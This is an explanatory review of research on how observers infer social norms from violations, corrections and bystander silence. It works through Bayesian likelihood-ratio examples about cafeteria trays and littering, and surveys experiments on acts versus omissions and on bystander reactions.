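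The Fully Connected model uses all of these numbers. The Joint Effect model leaves out the norm's effect on desires, so it uses the same figure with or without a norm: 45% of people want to drop the paper. Desire Mediation leaves out the norm's direct effect on behaviour. It might use figures of 65% for how many of the people who want to drop the paper do so, and 15% for how many of those who don't want to drop it do so anyway, with or without a norm.

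| | Fully Connected | Joint Effect | Desire Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of littering if the norm exists | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Probability of littering if it does not | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Norm estimate after littering | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Under Desire Mediation, dropping the paper is mainly evidence that Avery wanted to drop it. Many people want to litter even where there is a norm against it, so the belief that a norm exists hardly weakens. Under the Fully Connected model, a norm would have stopped many of the people who wanted to litter, so Avery's decision to go ahead is further evidence against the norm.

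The same reasoning applies to Darcy's silence. Desire Mediation explains it by Darcy not minding the paper, and some people don't mind litter even where there is a norm against it. The Fully Connected model also includes the pressure a norm would have put on Darcy to speak up even if Darcy didn't mind.

The Joint Effect model falls in between because it includes the direct effect of the norm but not the indirect one. The actual results followed the same order. Desire Mediation overestimated the litter norm the most, and the Joint Effect model overestimated it somewhat less.

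This explains why Desire Mediation can fail, but not why it failed on litter and did so well on the tray. Tan and Ong suggest that a prohibitive norm tends to conflict with what people want, so its direct restraining effect matters more. That may be right, but most people would also rather not carry a tray across a restaurant, so the conflict between duty and desire isn't obviously weaker there.

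### What the correlations can and can't distinguish

The desire-only model and the Fully Connected model both scored 0.944 on the tray. This counts against the claim that observers can't make accurate inferences without considering norms. Tan and Ong don't write out the equations for the simplified models, but if norms have no effect on anything in the desire-only model, nothing Bailey or Casey does can change its norm estimate. A model whose norm estimate never changes would then have matched the tray answers as closely as the researchers' preferred model.

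This is possible because the correlations appear to combine two kinds of judgement. For each story, the researchers plot eight average judgements from group E, four about the norm and four about what the characters wanted. If people's judgements about desires varied widely while their judgements about the norm stayed fairly high, a model could score well by getting the desires right, even if its judgement about the norm never changed. The very low score of the norm-only model, which has the opposite weakness, fits this explanation.

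A high correlation in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model captures how bystanders' reactions change the norm estimate. A correlation for the four norm judgements alone would have been more relevant, although four points are very few. The desire-only model did clearly worse than the Fully Connected model on the litter story (0.772 against 0.934), so that story provides most of the evidence for including norms.

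Even eight points are not many for ranking models. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the Fully Connected model's 0.934 for litter would run from about 0.67 to 0.99, which includes the scores of both rivals. This is only a rough guide, since all the models were tested against the same eight answers and a direct comparison could be more precise. But the Fully Connected model's average advantage over the Joint Effect model is 0.008, and it would be unwise to draw conclusions from such a small gap.

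Using averages is also a problem. The researchers suspect that participants differed too much from each other for the tray results to distinguish between the models. Some participants gave norms more influence than others did, and some may have had a different causal model. Differences in starting estimates alone could distort the comparison, even if everyone followed Bayes' rule.

In a hypothetical sample of two participants, one is certain that the tray norm exists and the other gives it a probability of 0.5. Both assign an abandoned tray a likelihood ratio of 0.5. After seeing one, the certain participant stays at 1 and the other drops to 0.33, so their average is 0.67. A model that starts from their initial average of 0.75 and uses the correct ratio predicts 0.60. A model that wrongly uses a ratio of 0.7 predicts 0.68, which is closer to the participants' actual average.

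When some participants are certain, averaging can therefore favour a model that gives too little weight to the evidence, as it did with Desire Mediation in the litter example. This could partly explain why Desire Mediation did so well on the tray story, particularly if more people were certain of the tray norm than of the litter norm. That is a guess, because the researchers say that participants were often certain but do not give separate numbers for the two stories.

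The results from groups A and D are probably better evidence for the Fully Connected model than the correlations are. But the same people judged how likely Bailey was to return the tray if there was a norm and if there wasn't, and being asked both questions probably encourages people to give different answers.

None of this much affects the direction of the changes. All three full models predict that the norm estimate falls after a violation and rises after a correction. A much cruder rule, such as "raise the estimate when someone objects and lower it when nobody does", would predict the same, but the experiment did not compare it with the models. The results show that people treat a bystander's correction as evidence of a norm, but not that they weigh this evidence by anything like the formula above.

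### Imagined reactions to familiar rules

Participants in group E answered questions in which they imagined having seen Casey ask Bailey to return the tray, or having seen Casey say nothing, with a picture of each possibility. They did not see either reaction as events unfolded.

The experiment probably made silence more noticeable than it is in real life. A diner in a restaurant rarely notices that someone at the next table has said nothing about a stranger's tray. The story established that Casey had seen everything, and the question then mentioned that Casey had said nothing. Participants also judged silence and correction in the same session, so they could easily compare them. The experiment therefore measures what people infer once they have noticed a silence, but not how often they notice one.

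The questions also stated the norm, that people should return their trays, and asked participants how likely it was to exist. A traveller, by contrast, has to think of the possible rule before estimating its probability. The stated rule was about what "people" should do, so it already applied to everyone, and participants had little chance to treat it as Casey's private principle. None of the models allowed for that possibility either, so the experiment assumes, more than it tests, that people think of norms as shared.

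Another problem was that many participants were already certain these familiar norms existed. Tan and Ong point out that this made it harder to detect a rise in the norm estimate after someone complied, and easier to detect a fall after a violation. They recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where participants have no idea what the norms might be. Partington and colleagues' imaginary island is somewhat unfamiliar in this way, but their videos didn't include bystanders who could react.

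### One story for each kind of norm

The experiment used only one story for each kind of norm, so we can't tell whether the results differed because the tray norm is prescriptive and the litter norm is prohibitive. Any other difference between the stories could also explain the difference in results. The researchers expected that people might respond differently to the two kinds of norm, since many people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions.

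The tray and litter stories differ in many ways. Bailey is in a restaurant, where staff may clear the table anyway, while Avery is on a public street. Littering is illegal in American cities and leaving a tray behind isn't, so participants who were thinking about the law would have had a separate reason to be confident that a norm against littering exists. Many restaurants expect customers to leave their plates, but there are hardly any streets where people are supposed to drop paper. The tray return station is a hint that the restaurant wants trays returned, and the researchers' description of the litter story includes no equivalent, such as a bin.

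A better test would use many stories of each kind and match them in other respects. Some stories could share a situation and differ only in what the rule requires. In one version, diners would have to move their chairs back to the wall after eating, and in another, they would have to leave the chairs where they were. If Desire Mediation still failed only for the prohibitions, the case that the kind of norm was responsible would be much stronger.

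### Work since 2019

No replication of the experiment seems to have appeared. Ong's online list of papers, *Publications*, runs into 2026 and includes no replication and no later experiment on how people infer norms. Most of Ong's work since 2019 has been about emotion, empathy and language models. Tan, the other author, moved towards artificial agents. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built the assumption of shared norms into programs that learn obligations and prohibitions. Their results show what such programs can learn, not whether people would answer the tray and litter questions the same way again.

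All three of the 2019 models assume that a norm either exists or doesn't, and that it acts on everyone directly, so Bailey cannot be wrong about whether there is one. In reality, Bailey might be a visitor who doesn't know about the norm, and Casey might be enforcing a rule that nobody else believes in. A simulation by other researchers bears on this assumption.

Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt (2024), in *Social norms as an interactive process*, simulated 50 agents, each with its own, possibly mistaken, belief about how much other people like to drink. How much each agent drank depended partly on its own desire and partly on that belief. The agents then tried to infer each other's true desires from how much they drank. In some simulations, they assumed that everyone drank as much as they wanted to. In others, they correctly took into account that other agents were also conforming.

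Allowing for conformity made the agents less accurate overall, although it should have helped. Each agent used its own view of the norm both as its guess at what the others thought the norm was and as its starting estimate of what they wanted. Small chance variations in what an agent saw early on then reinforced themselves, and the problem got worse as the tendency to conform increased.

Chen and colleagues' simulation doesn't contradict the tray and litter results, because it deals with descriptive norms and nobody in it corrects anybody. But an observer with the right causal model, which may be the Fully Connected model, can still reach the wrong answer by assuming that everyone else sees the norm the same way. If most of the diners are visitors too, Bailey's abandoned tray and Casey's silence are much weaker evidence against a local norm than they would be if both were regulars.

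## Why duties to act and bans on acting leave different evidence

People break a prescriptive norm, or duty, by failing to act, and a prohibitive norm, or ban, by acting. Tan and Ong's two stories could not show whether this difference affects what observers infer, but there is good reason to expect that it does, because at any moment people are not doing most of the things they could do. A diner eating soup is also not singing, littering or returning a tray. An omission is therefore usually harder to notice than an act.

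### Compliance and violations

Returning a tray means carrying it across the room, which takes some effort and is visible to anyone there. But someone who complies with a ban on littering looks like any other pedestrian. Most pedestrians have nothing to drop, so their not littering is hardly evidence of a norm.

Violations, unlike compliance, are easier to recognize when the norm is a ban than when it is a duty to act. Littering happens at a particular moment, usually because someone decided to drop the paper. Failing to return a tray has no clear moment, since a diner who stands up without it may only be going for coffee. Even after the diner leaves, an observer can't tell whether they refused to return the tray, forgot it, never noticed the return station or had a bad back.

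These innocent explanations weaken the evidence. In the invented cafeteria from earlier, diners leave their trays with probability 0.4 if there is a norm and 0.8 if there isn't. Suppose one diner in five simply forgets, whether or not there is a norm. Then 25% of the diners who remember leave their trays if there is a norm, and 75% if there isn't. A traveller who sees a diner look at the return station, shrug and walk out can rule out forgetting. The likelihood ratio is then 0.33 instead of 0.5, and the traveller's estimate of the probability that a norm exists drops from 0.6 to 0.33 instead of 0.43. If the diner runs out to take an urgent phone call, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes.

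### The two norms side by side

Suppose the traveller thinks a duty to return trays and a ban on littering each have a 0.6 probability of existing. Someone holding crumpled paper drops it with probability 0.05 if there is a ban and 0.3 if there isn't. Bystanders react to both violations as they did in the first cafeteria, so a correction has a likelihood ratio of 5 and silence has a ratio of 0.56. The last column shows a traveller who starts nearly certain of the ban.

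| | Tray duty | Litter ban | Litter ban, nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| After compliance | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| After a violation | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| After a violation and a correction | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| After a violation and silence | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Dropped paper is much stronger evidence against a norm than an abandoned tray. It divides the odds that the norm exists by 6, while the tray divides them by 2. A correction multiplies the odds by 5 in both cases. After a correction, the traveller who starts at 0.6 is therefore more confident of the tray duty than before anyone broke it, and slightly less confident of the litter ban.

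Complying with the duty is stronger evidence than complying with the ban. A returned tray multiplies the odds by 3, but someone who holds on to their paper multiplies them by only 0.95 / 0.7, or 1.36. It takes almost four such people to match one returned tray, and the traveller has to see that each of them has paper. If only one pedestrian in twenty has anything to drop, and the traveller can't tell which one, it takes about 87 people who drop nothing to match one returned tray. Dropped paper is as informative as before, because anyone who drops paper must have had some.

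These differences come from how often people do each thing. The traveller's possible changes in belief must average to zero, so the less expected outcome must change the estimate more. With these numbers, the traveller expects 15% of people with paper to drop it and 56% of diners to leave their trays. Acts are usually rarer than omissions, so they are usually better evidence. But almost everyone pays for a restaurant meal, so seeing a diner openly leave without paying would be strong evidence against a duty to pay, even though not paying is an omission. And in a city where most people cross the road on a red light, seeing one more person cross would be weak evidence about whether there is a ban.

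The invented figure of 0.05 for littering may also be too low. In the clean hospital garage that Cialdini and colleagues watched, 11% of visitors dropped the handbill. With 0.11 instead of 0.05, littering lowers the estimate to 0.35 and a correction raises it to 0.73, which is above the starting estimate. A fairly small change in this figure can therefore change whether a correction fully makes up for the littering.

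### Starting out nearly certain

Few people would give a ban on littering a probability of only 0.6. A traveller who starts at 0.99 still gives the ban a probability of 0.94 after seeing someone litter, and 0.90 if a bystander then says nothing. Even after the bystander's silence, this traveller is more confident of the ban than the other traveller is of the tray duty after a correction.

A correction raises this traveller's litter estimate by less than 5 percentage points and the other traveller's tray estimate by 36, although it multiplies the odds by 5 in both cases. Researchers who compared only these two rises might wrongly conclude that people pay much more attention to corrections when the norm is a duty. They could avoid this by comparing changes in the odds, or by choosing norms that people find equally plausible at the start.

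### Correcting an act and correcting an omission

A bystander can object to littering as soon as the paper hits the ground. Choosing when to object to an abandoned tray is harder. A bystander who speaks up when the diner stands may accuse someone who was about to return the tray, but one who waits until the diner has clearly left may have to run after them.

Suppose bystanders get a suitable moment to correct a diner in only half of the cases where one leaves a tray. The probability of a correction falls to 0.25 if there is a norm and 0.05 if there isn't. A correction still has a ratio of 5, but silence is weaker evidence against a norm, with a ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.56. After an abandoned tray and silence, the traveller's estimate that the norm exists is 0.37 instead of 0.29.

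When people correct an omission aloud, though, they often reveal which act they expect. If someone says "Please take your tray back", the traveller learns what to do after lunch. Someone who drops paper and hears "Don't do that" learns what to avoid, but not whether to look for a bin or put the paper in a pocket.

*Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how well language models learn a group's norms, points out that sanctions often carry no explicit information about which rule someone broke. This is a particular problem for omissions, because a person fails to do many things at once. If a regular frowns at a departing diner, the reason could be that the diner didn't return the tray, leave a tip, push in the chair or thank the cook. If the traveller considers only these four explanations and finds them equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25. A frown at someone who has just dropped paper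 on the pavement is much easier to interpret.

Words can also show how strong a norm is. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently distinguished between "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" behaviour, and made similar distinctions among duties. The calculations here do not account for these differences in strength.

### Which norms come to mind

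So far, the differences between duties and bans come from probability theory and invented numbers. Researchers have measured some of the inputs, such as how much people learn from acts and omissions and how harshly they judge them. But nobody seems to have tested whether the same correction changes people's belief in a duty more or less than their belief in a closely matched ban.

Observers have to think of a norm before they can estimate how likely it is to exist. In their first study, Malle and colleagues showed 119 people pictures of everyday places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Each person had up to a minute per picture to list either what they were supposed to do there, what they were allowed to do or what they were not allowed to do. People listed an average of 6.37 duties and 4.95 bans per picture, and they agreed with each other more about the duties.

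The duties were more specific to one place than the bans were. Of the ten most common duties for each picture, 87.5% appeared in no other picture's top ten, compared with 48.8% of the bans. The same differences appeared in a larger replication that used the word "forbidden" instead of "not allowed".

A second study, with about 320 people in the analysis, tested how quickly people recognize norms. Participants saw a picture of a place and then a series of actions, half of them typical answers for that place and half borrowed from other places. People who judged whether they were supposed to do each action took 1.09 seconds to say yes to typical actions and 1.33 seconds for borrowed ones. People who judged whether actions were forbidden were slower overall, and no faster for typical actions than for borrowed ones. They were also much worse at telling the two sets apart, scoring 0.50 on a standard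 measure where 0 means guessing, compared with 1.44 for people judging duties.

Malle and colleagues suggest that people think of what they should do in a place as soon as they see it, but think of a ban only when they consider the banned act. This would be efficient, because there is little point in recalling bans on acts one isn't considering. If this is right, a tray return station could make a traveller think of the duty to return trays before anyone has finished eating, but the traveller might not think of a ban until somebody broke it.

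The results also give a possible reason why people would start out more confident that a ban exists than that a duty does. If the same bans apply in many places, a traveller can reasonably expect to find them in a new one. But the study doesn't measure how confident a stranger would be. Participants judged familiar kinds of places and did not see anyone break a norm or react to a violation.

### Learning from acts and omissions

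*Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021) measured how much people learn from what others do and don't do in an online experiment with 276 participants. Each participant played a game with three computer-controlled players. The players took turns moving around a grid to collect stars, and could give up a move to "zap" another player. For some participants, a zap put its target out of the game for three turns, and for others, it gave the target a small bonus.

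The computer players either zapped often or avoided zapping, and after 70 turns a new set did the opposite. Participants adapted to the first group's behavior. They also adapted to the second group's, unless they had started among players who zapped to do harm and then played with a group that refrained.

Hertz then fitted a learning model to the participants' choices. Its learning rates give the fraction by which people close the gap between what they expected another player to do and what that player did. When zaps were harmful, the average rate was 0.41 after a zap and 0.12 after a player passed up a chance to zap. Someone who thought another player was 50% likely to zap would raise that estimate to about 71% after seeing a harmful zap, but lower it only to 44% after seeing the player refrain. When zaps were helpful, the rates were 0.44 and 0.30, so people learned more from acts than from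 inaction in both versions.

People also generalized more readily to the whole group from harmful zaps and withheld bonuses than from helpful zaps or restraint from harm. An observer with the same tendency might quickly conclude from one litterer that everyone in town litters.

Learning faster from acts than from omissions is not necessarily a bias, because an omission can have other explanations. A player who doesn't zap may have had something better to do that turn, just as a diner may have had a reason to leave the tray. Hertz's model counted an omission only when the player had somebody in range and was not heading for the nearest star. Observers in a cafeteria have to judge whether someone had the opportunity to act.

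The experiment concerned descriptive norms, and no bystander corrected anyone, so it can't show how people learn what a group approves of. Harmful zapping may also have persisted for other reasons. Participants zapped more overall when zaps did harm, which Hertz attributes to the competitive habits people bring to video games. Some participants may have believed that the new group was peaceful but kept zapping to win. The difference in learning rates is probably better evidence about omissions in general, since it appeared in both the harmful and helpful versions.

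In *The DOs and DON'Ts in social norms*, Bergquist and Nilsson (2019) told people in Sweden and the United States either what others choose or what others avoid in decisions about energy efficiency and sustainable food. In all three experiments, more people conformed when they learned what others avoid. This seems to conflict with the evidence above, but these participants didn't have to notice an omission, because the researchers told them about it. People may learn a good deal from an omission when somebody points it out, but little when they have to spot it themselves. The experiments measured whether people conformed, though, and people can conform without believing that anyone would disapprove if they didn't.

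### How harshly people judge each kind of violation

Bystanders may take breaking a ban more seriously than failing to do a duty. *Proscriptive versus Prescriptive Morality* (Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp, 2009) reports seven experiments on this with American students. In one, 173 students read about people deciding whether to do something good, such as giving a homeless man two dollars, or something bad, such as buying an expensive television while deep in debt. The students felt about equally strongly that people should do the good things and should not do the bad things, with average ratings of 6.83 and 6.94 out of 9. But they saw doing the good things as more a matter of personal choice than avoiding the bad things.

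Another 179 students read versions in which the person did the wrong thing. On a scale from 1 (very strong disapproval) to 9 (very strong approval), they rated people who did something bad 3.55 on average and people who failed to do something good 4.36. In a separate experiment, students gave more moral credit for good acts than for resisting bad ones.

If disapproval leads to corrections, people who drop litter should be corrected more often than people who leave trays. Suppose bystanders correct litterers with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5 when there is a norm, and still with probability 0.1 when there isn't. The traveller who started at 0.6 then raises the litter estimate to 0.64 after a correction, just above the starting point, and lowers it to 0.08 instead of 0.12 after silence.

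That step from disapproval to correction is an assumption, because the students only gave ratings. The scenarios also differed in more than the kind of norm. The bad acts included heavy gambling and wearing a skimpy dress to a funeral, and the good ones included volunteering for a food drive. The students may have disapproved more of gamblers than of people who skip food drives for reasons unrelated to acts and omissions.

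In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) avoided much of this problem by letting people do the same kind of wrong either by acting or by failing to act. In their first experiment, one participant, the owner, had a dollar, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents of it and taking 90. If the taker let the time run out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing. A third participant, who had no money at stake, could then fine the taker up to 30 cents.

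These bystanders fined takers an average of 20.8 cents for actively taking 90 cents, but only 14.4 cents for letting the time run out, even though the timeout left the owner with less. In a follow-up, takers could reach the timeout's outcome only by choosing it, and the average fine was 29.9 cents. So bystanders punished this outcome about twice as heavily when it came from a visible choice. The owners, however, rated the two ways of taking their money as about equally wrong.

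Takers seem to have expected this leniency. When nobody could fine them, 28% let the time run out, compared with 51% when a bystander could. An observer who assumes that omissions are innocent can be wrong, particularly when people know that someone is watching, because some may fail to act on purpose to avoid punishment.

Other research finds that people judge omissions less harshly than actions, though the size of the difference is uncertain. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports the difference for all twelve offences tested, including some about food, property and group loyalty. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, puts the average difference at 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It also found some signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published,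 so the true difference may be smaller.

### How often people comply

The worked example also assumes that people obey the litter ban much more often than the tray duty. Some evidence from young children supports this kind of difference. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues describe studies by Kochanska and others of children at four ages between 14 and 45 months. The children were better at obeying when told not to touch an attractive toy than when told to tidy up toys.

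Whether adults also comply more with bans is less clear. *Is Thou Shalt Not > Thou Shalt?*, a conference paper from August 2026, says that existing research has not clearly established whether bans influence behaviour more than duties do. The paper set out to test this with a meta-analysis of experiments that observed what people did instead of asking them. If people do comply more with bans, violations of bans will usually be rarer and therefore stronger evidence against a norm, provided that people would do the act fairly often without a ban. If hardly anyone wants to do something, seeing one person do it reveals little about whether there is a rule.

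### Restating a duty as a ban

Duties to act and bans on acting can leave different evidence, even when one is just a rewording of the other. For example, "return your tray" and "don't leave your tray" require the same thing of a diner. Leibo and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in their definition of normative behaviour for a choice between two options. On their account, returning the tray is normative if a convention encourages people to return it, discourages them from leaving it, or both.

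The objection is right that the likelihood ratio for an abandoned tray is the same however someone phrases the norm. But calling the norm a ban on leaving trays doesn't change what the traveller sees, so it is no clearer when the diner broke the norm or whether the diner just forgot.

*The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) provides good evidence that what people can see matters more than whether a violation is an act or an omission. Participants judged people who pressed a button to "opt out" of rescuing a victim as harshly as people who directly caused a death, even though the button clearly had no effect on the victim. Pressing it left physical evidence that the person had made a choice, though it didn't turn the failure to rescue into a killing.

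Rewording a ban as a duty also works neatly only when there are two options. A ban on littering lets someone put the paper in a bin, keep it in a pocket or give it to a friend, but a duty to use the bin allows only the first. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues suggest that "do not lie" and "tell the truth" may be essentially equivalent, but ask what the positive version of "do not steal" would be. Even the lying example is imperfect, because a person who says nothing neither lies nor tells the truth.

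The tray is a slightly awkward example of an omission because the diner leaves something behind, which an observer could describe as littering. Most omissions are harder to see. If someone fails to say good morning to a neighbour, the omission leaves no physical trace, and a traveller who was looking the other way would not know about it.

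## What observers conclude when bystanders say nothing

A bystander's silence is an omission, so an observer has to notice it and then guess the reason. Tan and Ong's experiment provides weaker evidence about silence than about the other reactions, because it did not separate the effect of silence from that of the violation. Later experiments have examined silence more closely, mostly in groups where several people can stay silent at once.

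### When nobody backs up the person who objects

In *The sound of silence*, Tirion, Mulder and colleagues (2024) studied what happens after someone objects. In three experiments, participants saw scenarios in which a person admitted to hosting or attending a party during a Covid-19 lockdown and someone else confronted them. The other people present supported the confronter, stayed silent or changed the subject. One experiment simulated a Zoom call.

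Participants thought the norm was stronger when bystanders supported the confronter than when they did not respond. Tirion and colleagues pooled the three experiments and described the effect as "large and robust". Support also made participants more willing to follow the norm themselves, but only in some of the experiments.

The researchers also asked participants how much they thought the bystanders agreed with the confronter. According to *Bystander support is crucial for tackling anti social behaviour*, the University of Bath's public summary of the research, participants who saw no one support the confronter concluded that the bystanders did not strongly agree, and therefore that the norm was weak. People can interpret a change of subject in the same way, even if the bystander only wanted to end an awkward moment.

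This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not fully establish it. The researchers controlled what the bystanders did, but not whether participants believed the bystanders agreed with the confronter. Some participants might have first decided that the norm was weak and therefore assumed that the bystanders disagreed.

The difference between support and silence also doesn't show whether support strengthened participants' belief in the norm, silence weakened it, or both. The traveller in the first cafeteria estimated the probability of a norm at 0.79 after one diner corrected another. Suppose a third diner backs up the correction with probability 0.6 if the norm exists and 0.15 if it doesn't (invented numbers again). Support raises the estimate to 0.94, and silence lowers it to 0.64, which is still well above the 0.43 from before anyone objected. So a correction that no one supports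 can still be evidence for the norm, even if it is much weaker evidence than a supported one.

It is unclear whether silence after a correction is stronger or weaker evidence against a norm than silence after a violation. The third diner may see no need to repeat what someone has just said, which would make the silence weaker evidence. But agreeing is easier than objecting first, so staying silent could also be a stronger sign that the diner doesn't support the rule. Tirion suggests that a nod may be enough to show agreement on a video call, and a person who won't even nod probably doesn't support the rule much.

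Lockdown rules were also an unusual case because participants already knew the rules existed. They were judging how strong the norm was, whereas the traveller doesn't know if there is one. The researchers leave situations in which everyone is a stranger to future work. Friends may stay silent to keep the peace, which matters less in a cafeteria full of strangers.

### Three bystanders and a racist insult

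Zapata, Sulik and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders’ collective responses set the norm against hate speech*, varied how many bystanders objected. British participants looked at cartoons in which a white person shouts a racist remark at a dark-skinned person in a public place, such as a bus stop, and bystanders either object or say nothing. Participants rated how harmful the incident was from 0 to 6.

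In the first experiment, with 329 participants, it made no significant difference whether a lone bystander objected or stayed silent. With three bystanders, participants rated the incident as more harmful if all three stayed silent (median 6) than if two objected (median 5).

The second experiment had 269 participants and always showed three bystanders, of whom none, one, two or all objected. Participants saw less harm when all three objected, but opposition from two had no significant effect. Zapata and colleagues conclude that only unanimous opposition reduces the perceived harm.

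That conclusion is a little stronger than the results. Harm ratings also fell as the number of objectors rose, although unanimity explained the ratings better. The reported standard error for the effect of the number of objectors is implausibly small, less than a hundredth of those for the other two effects, so it is hard to know how much weight to give that result. And in the first experiment, two objectors out of three were enough to make a difference.

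The researchers asked about harm but not about whether a norm against racist abuse existed. In their interpretation, a group's reaction signals that the abuse is tolerated or condemned, which changes how harmful it seems. But three people who stand up to an abuser may also comfort and protect the victim, which would reduce the harm even if nobody learned anything about a norm. The differences were also small. Most ratings were already near the top of the scale, so a lone bystander's silence could hardly have made the incident look worse.

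In an exploratory question in the first experiment, participants estimated how many supporters the perpetrator had, and they counted more when more bystanders were silent. Some participants apparently took silence for agreement with the perpetrator. Zapata and colleagues point out that participants may also have counted the victim, who was silent too.

### How often people who disapprove say nothing

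Observers who treat silence as agreement will often be wrong if people who hold a norm usually keep quiet when someone breaks it. In *The Relationship Between Perceived Violation of Social Norms and Social Control*, Brauer and Chekroun (2005) staged five violations in France to measure how often this happens. Each of 398 people witnessed one violation with no other bystander who might step in, except at the shop, where other customers were queuing. The researchers counted anything from an angry look to an insult as a reaction. They also asked 500 other people, in the same places, how strongly each act violated society's norms and how much they would personally suffer from it.

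| Violation | Reacted | Against norms (1 to 9) | Personal effect (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taping a poster over a bus timetable | 26% | 7.22 | 4.02 |
| Cutting in line at a shop | 40% | 7.22 | 4.73 |
| Littering in the entrance hall of an apartment building | 79% | 7.42 | 6.62 |
| Throwing a bottle into the bushes in a park | 40% | 8.12 | 5.94 |
| Drawing graffiti in a shopping centre lift | 42% | 8.24 | 4.65 |

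Overall, 52% did nothing, even though people considered all five acts clear violations. Customers who lost their place in a queue were victims rather than just bystanders, but 60% of them did nothing.

Most bystanders who reacted did so quietly. The most common reaction was an angry look, which 28% of the bystanders gave. An observer who couldn't see their faces would have thought that at least 80% of the bystanders had not reacted.

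People expect to react much more often than bystanders actually do. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 69% said they would react, and 53% said they would make a polite comment to the offender. Only 9% of the real bystanders made one. About half of the people the researchers approached refused to fill in the questionnaire, and those who agreed may have been unusually public-spirited, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

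If observers expect others to speak up as readily as they imagine they would themselves, they will treat silence as stronger evidence against a norm than it is. About 65% of questionnaire respondents predicted that they would say something to the offender, but 13% of real bystanders did. If 2% would speak up without a norm, a traveller who puts the probability of a norm at 0.43 and hears no remark should lower that estimate to 0.40, based on the 13% figure. A traveller who believes the 65% figure would lower it to 0.21.

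Across the five situations, the reaction rate was unrelated to how far people thought the act went against norms, but it rose with how much the act affected them personally. However, there were only five situations, and the ratings of how far the acts went against norms all fell between 7.2 and 8.3.

In *Descriptive norms, prescriptive norms, and social control*, Brauer and Chaurand (2009) asked 1,048 people in eight countries about 46 acts, from loud nose-blowing to stealing a magazine. People in every country said they would be more likely to react to the more deviant acts. People tend to overestimate how often they would react, but Brauer and Chaurand note that predicted and actual reaction rates correlated at 0.84 across the five staged situations, so people seem to know fairly well which acts they would react to more.

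Whether bystanders object probably depends on both how serious the offence is and whether it affects them. They rarely object to trivial offences, and they object to serious ones mainly when they are affected themselves. Bystanders often stay silent even about grave misconduct. They intervened in only 28% of witnessed harassment incidents, according to *Bystander Intervention During Public Harassment*.

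### How other people's presence keeps bystanders quiet

Bystanders are sometimes less likely to object when others are watching too. Chekroun and Brauer (2002), in *The bystander effect and social control behavior*, tested this with graffiti in a shopping-centre lift and littering in a park. In a first study, they asked 200 people, who thought the two violations were equally unacceptable but felt that the littering affected them more. Local people cherished the small park, while the shopping centre was private property with its own cleaners.

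The researchers then staged both violations in front of one, two or three people. People who were alone reacted about 42% of the time in either place. If each person in a group of three had been as likely to react as a person alone, all three would have stayed silent in 19% of the groups (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58), and at least one would have reacted in the other 81%.

In the lift, somebody reacted in only 59% of the groups of three. In the park, the figure was 77%, close to the 80% that the researchers predicted from how often lone visitors reacted. They repeated the park study with a man littering alone, in case the two women who littered in the first study had affected the result, and again found no sign that being in a group made people less likely to react.

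This kind of inhibition has three common explanations. People may fear embarrassing themselves, they may take other people's inaction as a sign that they are supposed to do nothing, or they may feel less responsible because somebody else could act. Chekroun and Brauer think that these matter less when people feel personally involved, but their data don't show which of them inhibited people in the lift. The two places also differed in other ways, such as how much of a hurry people were in.

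The researchers had trouble finding violations that provoked enough reactions to study. When their actors threw paper or emptied a car ashtray on the pavement, almost none of the French passers-by intervened. Tan and Ong's litter story describes a very similar situation. If Darcy, the bystander in that story, reacts like those passers-by, Darcy's silence is almost no evidence about whether there is a norm against littering.

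A whole group can stay silent even when everyone in it would welcome an objection. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, show this with a mathematical model of helping, for example by giving up a seat on a bus. Each witness fears that someone will disapprove if they step in. If each of *N* other people would disapprove with probability *r*, the probability that at least one of them does is

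*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If disapproval hurts a witness twice as much as approval pleases them, the witness steps in only when *s* is below one third. With *r* at 0.12, *s* is 0.32 when three people could disapprove and 0.40 when four could. Adding the fourth person is enough to stop this witness from stepping in, even though nobody has become less favourable to helping.

The same reasoning should apply to corrections, perhaps more strongly, because a person who is corrected is quite likely to take it badly. But this extends the model. Ng and Clifton did not build it to explain norm enforcement, and they compared it with studies of bystanders in general.

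### Norms about correcting people

People may also stay silent because they think silence is proper. A metanorm is a norm about who should sanction violations of other norms, and how. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people how appropriate they found various reactions to behaviour such as listening to music through headphones at a funeral.

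On a scale from 0 to 5, doing nothing received an average rating of 2.67 and an angry remark 2.61, followed by gossip and then avoiding the person in future. Doing nothing had the highest rating in 31 countries and the angry remark in the other 26. The samples were not representative, and people might have preferred a polite request to an angry remark. But in many countries, a bystander who ignores a minor violation seems to be doing what others consider right.

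In 17 of the 31 countries that favoured doing nothing, gossip was the most acceptable sanction. A traveller there might see no one react to a violation and miss the complaints afterwards. People in richer countries tended to find gossip more appropriate and physical confrontation less appropriate.

In every country, people found inaction less appropriate when the violation was worse. Silence about a serious violation should therefore be stronger evidence that no norm exists. But fear of a backlash makes silence weaker evidence, and Douglas and colleagues cite research in which people reported more of this fear when the violation was more severe.

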